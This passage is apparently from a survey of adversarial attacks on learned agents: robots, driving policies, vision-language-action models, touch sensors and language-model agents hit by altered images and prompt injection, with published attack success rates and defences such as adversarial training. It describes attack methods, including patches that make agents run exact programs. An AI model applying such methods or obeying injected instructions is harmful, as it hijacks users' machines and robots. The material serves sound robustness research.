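Shi and colleagues then trained the ANYmal controller further in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned attacker in 5% of cases. They kept this share small because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious.

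After retraining, new attackers failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller soon lost its balance, but the retrained one recovered. Retraining barely affected ordinary performance, changing the average error in following speed commands on four kinds of terrain by less than 0.01 metres per second.

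This is a better outcome than in Go, where new attackers kept defeating the retrained programs. One possible reason is that the attacker had far less freedom, since it could change only a few quantities within narrow limits. The researchers did not attack the robot's 208 height measurements of the ground ahead, and they say their method might not work well with so many numbers.

Their experiments with the simpler controller also show that retraining can leave a robot vulnerable to attacks that its developers did not include. They first retrained the controller against an attacker that could push only towards one side. A new attacker that could push both ways then made the robot fall by pushing towards the other side.

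### Painted lines and roadside patterns

Research on learned driving policies has mostly used simulators. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, added black lines to the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. A human driver would take the lines for skid marks or repairs. The researchers attacked two controllers that turn camera images directly into steering and speed, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by reinforcement learning with A3C.

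This was a black-box attack. A search program chose the position and angle of the lines, measured their effect on the simulated car, and used the result to choose the next pattern. The reinforcement learning driver was easier to mislead, but it also drove worse on unfamiliar roads, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning itself makes a driver more fragile.

The researchers therefore concentrated on the imitation-trained driver. The table shows the results of 600 simulated runs for each kind of road, each using a pattern chosen by the search program. One run can count in several columns.

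| Road | No violation | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These percentages apply to patterns that the program had already learned to aim at a weak spot, not to random lines on random roads. They also depend on what the program tries to maximize. The table comes from searches for the largest total change in steering. When the program instead tried to maximize the sum of the steering angles in one direction, only 9.5% of right-turn runs ended in a collision. Opposite angles cancel out in that sum, as when a car on a straight road swerves one way and then steers back.

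The car steered back because it had trained from slightly wrong starting positions and learned to recover. This made it harder to attack on straight roads. Steering it somewhere specific was even harder. At junctions, the researchers tried to make it take a different exit without breaking any traffic rule, and succeeded in 0% to 25.9% of attempts, depending on the turn.

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, also tried to steer a car to a chosen place. The driving agent was trained with reinforcement learning in a simple top-down racing game, and the attacker had access to its weights. They trained a model to predict how the scene would change, then used it to design a single fixed rectangle beside the track, meant to lead the car to a target within 25 steps. The attack resembles Lin and colleagues'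 enchanting attack, except that the pattern cannot change once placed.

The pattern lowered the reward over those steps by 18% on a straight section and by 32% on both the left and right bends. A random pattern had no effect on the straight section or the left bend, but lowered the reward by 11% on the right bend. The attack did not fully succeed on the straight section, where the target was completely off the road but the car ended up only partly off it. The attack was also weaker when part of the rectangle was outside the car's view, which would be a problem for any roadside object used to attack a moving vehicle.

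Newer driving systems have the same kind of weakness, though the tests are less direct. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested DiffusionDrive, a planner trained to imitate human driving, on recorded drives with added patches. The patches raised the share of plans that brought the car dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The attacker could change only what a patch in the scene would change. Because the drives were recordings, the planner's mistakes did not affect what happened next, and it had no chance to correct them.

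Testing on a moving car is harder to arrange safely. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested policies trained by imitation on live data from a real vehicle, but the policies did not control the vehicle. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little work on complete driving systems, in which each decision affects the next observation. The large error rates above are therefore good evidence that these networks respond to irrelevant patterns, but much weaker evidence of how often a real car, with other sensors and safety systems, would crash.

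### Patches against vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers train these models mainly by imitation, using recordings of robots carrying out tasks. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) was an early study of patches against them, and later studies have reduced what the attacker needs. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for instance, includes an attacker who can only submit images and instructions and record the movements the model outputs.

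Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a single square patch, 25 centimetres wide, that disrupts a robot's handling of whichever object it lies under. They had the weights of one model, FastWAM, which also learns to predict how a scene will develop. They searched for the patch that most changed the values in the network's last layer before it outputs a movement, rather than choosing a wrong movement for the robot to make. This allowed them to use the same patch for tasks that require different movements.

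The researchers tested the patch in simulation on four groups of tabletop tasks, with 100 attempts per group. The simulator drew the patch correctly for two camera views and hid any part of it that was behind an object or the robot's arm. The table shows how often the robot completed its task. LaWAM is a similar model that the researchers attacked without using its weights or outputs to design the patch.

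| Tasks | FastWAM, no patch | FastWAM, random patch | FastWAM, designed patch | LaWAM, no patch | LaWAM, random patch | LaWAM, designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 93% | 42% | 11% | 98% | 82% | 19% |
| Spatial | 98% | 55% | 49% | 100% | 97% | 63% |
| Object | 96% | 69% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Goal | 95% | 83% | 62% | 98% | 90% | 49% |
| Average | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |

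A random patch reduced FastWAM's successes by a third, so much of its weakness is poor tolerance of anything unusual on the table. In the spatial tasks, the designed patch did hardly more harm than the random one. The results for LaWAM are better evidence of a true adversarial effect, because random patches had little effect on that model, but it failed in nearly two-thirds of attempts with the designed one. The LaWAM case is also more realistic for an outside attacker.

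Tests on real robots, all in laboratories, have given similar results but are small. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a patch made without access to the victim model caused every tested run on a real arm to fail, including three trials with the patch in different places. Three failures in three trials are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used only the beginning of a run to design a patch for the rest of it, and report much lower task success rates in simulation and on real robots.

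Attackers can use written signs against models that can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed misleading written commands to vehicles and drones controlled by general vision-language models, which had not learned to drive or fly by reinforcement learning. The researchers could send inputs to the models but had no access to their weights. In the best case, the attack on a small real vehicle succeeded in at least 87% of attempts. Wording alone was not enough, and in one example a sign that read "Proceed" had no effect on a simulated car until the researchers changed the sign's colours.

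### False readings from a sense of touch

An outsider can also influence sensors other than cameras. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked magnetic touch sensors, which robots use to judge how firmly they are holding something. These sensors contain a magnet in soft material. Pressure moves the magnet, and the sensor converts the change in the magnetic field into a force reading. Another magnet nearby can therefore create a false force reading or cancel a real one.

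Some sensors already guard against stray magnetic fields by comparing readings from several points close together and discarding whatever is the same at all of them. This removes the field of the Earth or of a distant loudspeaker, but not that of a small magnet right next to the sensor, which differs from point to point. The researchers hid thin magnetic tags under ordinary-looking labels on objects. The attacker needed brief access to the object and had to know which model of sensor the robot used, but needed no access to the robot.

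They tested the tags with a commercial sensor on two laboratory robots. One, a small arm, was supposed to pick up a paper box and stop squeezing at a force of 1.3 to 2 newtons. It succeeded in all 20 trials without a tag. With a tag that raised the reading, the sensor indicated a firm grip before the arm had properly touched the box, and the arm dropped it. With a tag that lowered the reading, the arm kept squeezing until it crushed the box.

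The other robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid that was supposed to touch a vase and withdraw. One tag made it withdraw before reaching the vase, and another made it push the vase over.

To measure reliability, the researchers shifted the arm's grip away from the tag and made 20 attempts at each distance. They report a success rate above 95% for shifts of up to 8 millimetres and a lower rate at 9 millimetres or more. These rates are only for the tag that raised the reading on the arm, and the researchers give no comparable rate for the humanoid.

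Both controllers followed fixed paths and compared the force with a threshold, and neither was trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. PhantomTac therefore does not show how a learned policy would respond, but it does show that an outsider can alter a robot's observations without touching the robot, which many attacks on agents assume. A learned policy might do better if it had learned to compare touch with other signals, since a motor working hard while the sensor reports no contact suggests that something is wrong. The paper proposes such a check as a defence but does not test it.

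### Attacks outside research and demonstrations

Researchers carried out all of these attacks in simulators, in laboratories or on recorded data. None involved a saboteur fooling the learned controller of a robot or vehicle in normal use, but this does not prove that no such attack has happened.

iThome's conference report *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes a staged public demonstration in Taiwan. A robot dog controlled by a vision-language-action model made a heart gesture at a photograph of a smiling woman. When a presenter covered part of the photograph with a flyer containing words about combat, the dog raised its front legs to punch. The security company VicOne, which trained the model, sells protection for robots and so had a commercial interest in the demonstration.

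Sensor interference also happens outside laboratories. The same article mentions false GPS signals that affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports. Those signals misled navigation equipment, not a learned controller, but they show that some attackers have the means and a reason to falsify a vehicle's sensor readings.

The lack of known cases is more reassuring the more people have tried. If 300 attempts had all failed, one could be fairly confident that the success rate was below about 1%. Nobody knows the number of attempts, and it may be close to zero. Attackers have had opportunities, since robotaxis drive in ordinary traffic, but they may have had little to gain or easier methods to choose from. In 2025, for example, security researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw that lets an attacker take full control of several Unitree robots, including the G1, without having to fool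 their sensors.

Successful attacks might also go unrecognized. A dropped box or a sudden swerve looks like an ordinary fault, and a sticker used in an attack may be gone before anyone investigates. According to VicOne's chief executive, CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, has almost no entries for attacks on robots' sensors, and nobody systematically tracks attacks on their models. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence that such attacks have not caused frequent, obvious accidents, but very weak evidence that today's controllers would withstand an attack.

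## Manipulated inputs to language-model agents

Many language models are now reinforcement learning agents too. Developers reward them during training for completing tasks, then let them operate computers, browsers and other software. OpenAI, for example, restarted a large reinforcement learning run for a frontier model in August 2026. These agents observe web pages, screenshots and tool results, and they act by writing text that other software turns into clicks, keystrokes or commands.

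Outsiders can write some of these observations. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry malicious instructions. An attacker may therefore insert instructions into the agent's observations by listing an item for sale.

Studies of language-model agents usually report not lost return but the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The studies below show that these agents are fragile, but none compares models trained with and without reinforcement learning, so they do not show that reinforcement learning causes the fragility.

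### Altered images and injected instructions

One way to manipulate a language-model agent is to make small, gradient-based changes to the pixels of an input image, as in an attack on an Atari agent.

In prompt injection, the attacker writes an instruction into something the agent will read, such as a web page. The agent reads the text correctly but obeys the instruction as if it came from the user. The user's request and the text of the page reach the model as one long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only data. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to make this distinction among the conditions for a model to respond safely under attack.

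Even if a model resisted every pixel perturbation, it could still follow an injected instruction. Ignoring all such instructions would not prevent it from mistaking one product for another when an image has been altered. Some attacks combine the two methods by altering an image so that another program describes it with text the attacker chose.

### Altered product pictures

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on agents that use shopping sites, classified advertisements and a discussion forum. In its 200 tasks, the attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only one image or one piece of text in their own listing. Some attacks were meant to mislead the agent about a fact, such as an item's colour or price, and others to make it take an action, such as adding an item to the shopping cart.

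The image took up less than 5% of the page, and each pixel value could change by at most 16/256. This limit is about sixty times the 0.001 change that halved returns on Atari. The change is still hard to see, and saving the image in whole brightness steps does not erase it.

Many web agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each image in words for the main model. If the attacker has the captioner's weights, PGD can find the change δ to image x that makes the attacker's chosen text z most likely:

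max_δ log π_captioner(z | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An attacker without access to any part of the agent has to rely on transfer. Wu, Shah and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, an open model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description get similar lists. They altered the image until its list resembled the list for the attacker's text, hoping the agent's model would react the same way. The table shows the results for agents that use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

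| What the attacker changed | Where GPT-4o got its image captions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | (not an image attack) | 40% |
| Image, using the captioner's weights | An open captioner | 31% |
| Image, using CLIP | GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| Image, using CLIP | No captions | 10% |

In the attack that succeeded 31% of the time, the altered image fooled the captioner 92% of the time, but GPT-4o followed the false caption in only about a third of those cases. The same attack succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-4V, an older model. The 10% result is the most direct test of altered pixels alone, because the agent received no caption.

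These rates are for agents already on the manipulated listing, where the researchers started each one. The researchers also used only tasks that a leading agent had completed without an attack. In a separate simulated test of the CLIP attack, the success rate rose from 13% to 38% when the image's relative size in the screenshot increased from 1/16 to 1/2. When no other text described the original image, the rates were 29% and 55%. A phone screen that shows one large picture may therefore be riskier than a crowded web page.

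Telling GPT-4o to ignore suspicious instructions did not help. The captioner attack's success fell to almost zero when GPT-4o captioned every image itself and replaced any caption that differed from its own. But the CLIP attack had already corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so an attacker who knew about this check could target the check too.

### Altered patches on a computer screen

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that control a Windows computer through screenshots. The attacker altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. The agents used open Llama 3.2 vision models, whose weights the attacker had.

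The aim was much more exact than in the shopping tests. The image had to make the agent write a specific program of 33 or 52 tokens, which the computer would then run. One program filled the computer's memory and the other opened an explicit website. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent's output matched the program exactly.

A patch made for one user request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It also worked with new requests 31% to 100% of the time, but never on a new screenshot. The researchers then optimized each patch for 12 requests and 12 screenshots. This took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000, but the patches worked in situations the attacker had not prepared for. The table gives the range across both programs and both locations.

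| Situation in the test | Agent always picks the likeliest token | Agent samples its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screenshots used to make the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests, screenshots and screen-reading software | 40–98% | 24–71% |

The patches also worked when the agent came across them partway through a task. In one test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site before it reached the patch. On new screenshots, the attack then succeeded 38% to 67% of the time.

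A single patch optimized for three Llama models worked on all three at least 92% of the time, but it did not transfer to a fourth model from the same family. The CLIP attack, by contrast, had some success against GPT-4o without access to its weights. The attacks' different aims may explain the different results. An attack only has to be roughly right to change how a model interprets a picture, whereas a 33-token program fails if a single token is wrong.

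An attacker using this method is therefore much more likely to succeed against agents built on open models. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a very low success rate could matter, because one image can reach many agents. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still mean hundreds of compromised computers.

### Published success rates for injected instructions

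Developers now test models for prompt injection before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The figures below are for 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. All concern injected instructions, not optimized images. Gray Swan is a security company that runs its own tests.

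| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
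| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attempts | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average over attempts | 2.94% | TechRepublic |

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

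1 − (1 − p)^k

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, depart from this formula. On a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The gap suggests that the model is much more vulnerable in some situations than in others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the weak ones but keep failing in the rest. An attack can therefore be likely to work on particular tasks even when the average success rate is low.

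The tests also differ too much to be used to rank developers. OpenAI reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while Gray Swan reports the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts did. Even results from one developer can be hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% on coding in February 2026, but the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in the same test in which Fable 5 had 0.41%. Either the attacks had become stronger or the newer model was more vulnerable.

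The best published result is for Opus 5 in a browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the attacks an agent might encounter, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But real attackers choose the situations that suit them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Some of the protection comes from safeguards outside the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, which allowed 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 was controlling a computer, reducing the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

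### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models could be easier or harder to attack. A better model should be better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions in a product description. But it is also better at carrying out any instructions it does accept, including an attacker's.

Wu, Shah and colleagues found signs of both effects. Across the models and set-ups they tested, agents that completed more ordinary tasks also tended to complete more of the attacker's. For example, an attacker can't make an agent fill a shopping cart if the agent can't find the cart. GPT-4o was an exception, since it did well on ordinary tasks and resisted attacks better than GPT-4V. The researchers guess that OpenAI had trained it to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. If so, the improvement came from that specific training rather than from general ability.

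The 2026 results are more encouraging but have the same problem of interpretation. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In its agent safety tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also finds that the newer model is in one respect more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

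Progress has not been uniform, however. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. Developers also train models to resist attacks. OpenAI, for example, used self-play to train an attacker called GPT-Red, which generates injections much as SA-RL generates false observations for a robot. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own messages, and 3.77% of its indirect ones. Published rates show that newer models are harder to hijack, but not how much of the improvement comes from greater ability and how much from training against attacks.

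### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They gave the models no training against the attacks and no information about them.

In the test most similar to an agent's work, the model had to answer a question using a web page. The researchers had inserted instructions into the page telling the model to output a particular word instead. More injections made the attack more effective, but with enough reasoning by the model, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The result was similar when the model read a series of web results with injections in the last one. These tests are weak evidence of how the model would perform on a long task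 on a real website, because getting a model to output a word is a much simpler aim than hijacking a series of actions.

The same researchers tested a version of o1 with vision on images altered within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Longer reasoning improved the model's accuracy on these images, but it also improved accuracy on the unaltered ones, so part of the gain came from better image recognition. The perturbations had been made to attack Google's Bard, so the experiment tested transferred attacks and not the strongest attack on o1.

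A harder test gave the attacker the model's weights. The attacker used gradients to choose the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, rather than writing words. An outsider could not do this through an ordinary web page, but the test shows how the model performs on an optimized input. Longer reasoning helped the model resist the attack in nearly all the mathematical tasks tested, although an attacker who controlled enough of these lists still often succeeded.

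Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" attack, which gets the model to reason only briefly and so makes it easier to mislead. The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for it because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also tested whether longer reasoning improves robustness, using 12 smaller open models. They cut the reasoning off at a set length or prompted the model to continue. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompt had told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and longer reasoning apparently gave them more chance to notice and apply this rule.

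The result reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the injected instruction did not affect the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If each token independently has a 0.0001 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens but about 80% for 16,000.

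A harmful sentence in a model's reasoning may do no damage if the model rejects it before answering. But an agent that calls tools while it reasons can act on that sentence before it reaches a final answer, as Wu, Xiang and colleagues demonstrated in a small experiment. Such an agent can therefore do harm even if its final answer is safe.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation for reasoning helped most when the model had already learned to cope with attacked inputs, for example through adversarial training, and that differences in model size did not explain this. The paper's hypothesis is that a model can apply a security rule to an attacked input only if the input's parts resemble something from training. A model that misreads an altered image will reason from the wrong description, no matter how long it reasons.

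Computation spent on checking can backfire if the attacker can reach the checker. Wu, Shah and colleagues added an evaluator, which reviews the GPT-4o agent's work and can make it try again, and separately a search method, which scores several possible actions before choosing one. With the captioner attack, the results were:

| Agent | Attack reaches only the main model | Attack also reaches the added component |
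|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31% | – |
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| With search | 26% | 38% |

The added component protected the agent only when it received an accurate description of the page. Attacks on the evaluator or the scoring step alone still succeeded 8% of the time, even though the main model received accurate captions.

Figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 suggest that reasoning helps models resist attacks but matters less than the kind of task. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that in coding tests with 200 attempts, extended thinking reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 17.5% to 10.0%. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack with or without extended thinking. On computer use, however, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 78.6% success rate even with extended thinking, so it did not make up for whatever made that setting easier to attack.

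## Training agents to withstand altered observations

The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it learns, so that it gets used to false observations. This method, called adversarial training, is standard for image classifiers, but early attempts with agents failed badly. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on the Hopper robot while attacking half of the training steps. The agent earned an average return of 174 when it was not under attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. An agent attacked at every training step earned 6, which means it fell over almost at once.

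These agents did not become robust either. Under the strongest of five attacks, the agent trained with attacks on half its steps earned a reward of 42, while the ordinary agent earned 734. A DQN that learned Pong with half its frames under attack had a return of about 10 instead of 21 when not attacked, and still lost every point when attacked.

### Why attacks can stop an agent from learning

An image classifier still gets the correct labels during adversarial training, but an agent learns only from its rewards, and it must earn some before it can tell good actions from bad ones. In Hopper, an untrained agent falls within a few steps. If attacks make it fall just as soon after a good action as after a bad one, its returns will be similar either way, and it can't learn which actions are better.

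Schott and colleagues describe this loss of feedback and two related problems. Strong attacks can trap an agent in a part of the environment where it earns little reward. They can also make the task unsolvable for any policy. Weak attacks avoid these problems but do little to prepare the agent for stronger ones.

The attack used in the Hopper training may also have targeted the wrong observations. It searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value, but the most harmful observation is the one that leads the agent to take the worst action. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much each problem contributed.

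### The best policy under attack may be random

In an ordinary MDP, an agent never needs to act at random, because some fixed choice of action in each state is always at least as good. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is not true under attack. Their three-state example is small enough to check every fixed policy. The agent earns 1 when it leaves S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and the attacker may show it any of the three states. With γ = 0.99, the returns under the strongest attack are:

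| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Any of the six other fixed policies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The six other fixed policies stay after some observations and move after others, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong choice.

The example also shows why there may be no policy that is best in every state. To earn 100 from S2, the agent has to stay at every step, whatever it observes. But if it starts in S1, it never leaves and earns nothing, while the random policy earns 50. A developer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most, a choice that never arises in an ordinary MDP.

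These results apply to agents that react only to the current observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses its grid of traps to show that memory can help. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which observations give incomplete information about the state and the best action can depend on the past. On the grid, a policy with only eight memory states almost cancelled the attack that had repeatedly sent the ordinary agent into a trap, although the attacker did not adapt to the new policy.

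### How much return an attack can cost

Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack does little harm if it barely changes the agent's action probabilities. They measure the change by the total variation distance D_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If an attack changes the probabilities of moving up and down from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.70 and 0.30, the distance is 0.03. With V(s) for the expected return from state s without an attack and Ṽ(s) for the return under the strongest attack, the bound is

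max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802. The constant is this large because a small change in behaviour at every step also changes which states the agent reaches later.

Discounted returns in this case lie between −100 and 100, so an attack can reduce the return by at most 200. The bound reaches 200 when the probabilities shift by 200/19,802, or about 0.01, and is uninformative for larger shifts. For the shift of 0.03 above, the bound is 594, nearly three times the largest possible loss. For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so the bound is useful only if no allowed perturbation changes any action.

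The bound guarantees little in practice, but it suggests training the agent so that its action probabilities change as little as possible when its observations are altered.

### The smoothness penalty

Total variation distance is hard to compute for most policies, so Zhang and colleagues used the inequality D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a robot controlled by PPO, let μ_j be the mean torque at joint j and σ_j its standard deviation. If the standard deviations do not depend on the observation, the divergence is simply

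D_KL = Σ_j (μ_j(ŝ) − μ_j(s))² / (2σ_j²)

Keeping the divergence small therefore means keeping the mean torques steady when s changes to ŝ. The researchers added the worst case for each state visited in training to PPO's usual loss:

loss = PPO loss + κ · Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_KL(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

A larger κ makes the policy smoother. Computing the penalty requires finding the worst ŝ, but a plain gradient search cannot leave its starting point, ŝ = s, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. One version of the method adds random noise to the search. Another calculates an upper bound on how far the network's output can move and trains the network to lower that bound.

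For a DQN, the penalty protects the top-rated action a* instead:

Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

If some perturbation makes another action score 0.3 higher than a*, that state adds 0.3 to the penalty. Once a* outscores every other action by at least the small margin c under every allowed perturbation, the term stays at −c and no longer affects training.

With either penalty, the agent still plays ordinary episodes during training and the perturbations enter only through the penalty, so its rewards remain informative. This is probably a large part of why the method succeeded where simple adversarial training failed. Each cell in the table gives the natural return and then the return under attack. The attack is the strongest of five for the robots, and PGD with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness step, for the Atari games.

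| Task | Ordinary agent | Half of training under attack | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The robot results use the noisy search and the Atari results use the upper limit. PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so the researchers trained at least 15 robot agents with the penalty and 15 without it for each task. The penalty consistently improved the median return under attack, but in Hopper the best attack still removed 60% of the return of the agent trained with it.

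### Training against a learned attacker

A smoother network does not help an agent whose strategy is already risky, such as the one on the grid of traps. To correct this weakness, the agent has to train against attacks planned over multiple steps.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposes alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains the agent together with an SA-RL attacker:

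1. Hold the attacker fixed, let the agent play with altered observations, and update the agent with PPO.
2. Hold the agent fixed, let the attacker play against it, and update the attacker with PPO.
3. Repeat until training ends.

The attacker starts untrained, so its attacks are weak at first and improve along with the agent. This may be why ATLA agents still learn their task. The researchers also gave some agents a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from earlier steps, because their theory implies that this information is useful under attack. The table gives natural returns and returns under the strongest of six types of attack.

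| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
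| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory did little for agents that had never trained against an attacker, but it improved every ATLA agent. ATLA alone barely helped in Ant, where the penalty alone did much better. The combination was the most robust in all four tasks, which supports the idea that an oversensitive network and a strategy that leaves no room for error are separate weaknesses in agents.

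Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker with their PA-AD attacker and called the method PA-ATLA. PA-AD needs the victim's weights, which a developer training the victim already has. In Ant, the PA-ATLA agent had a return of 5,469 without an attack and at least 2,986 under each of five attacks. PA-AD reduced the return of the best ATLA agent, which had trained against a different attacker, to 220.

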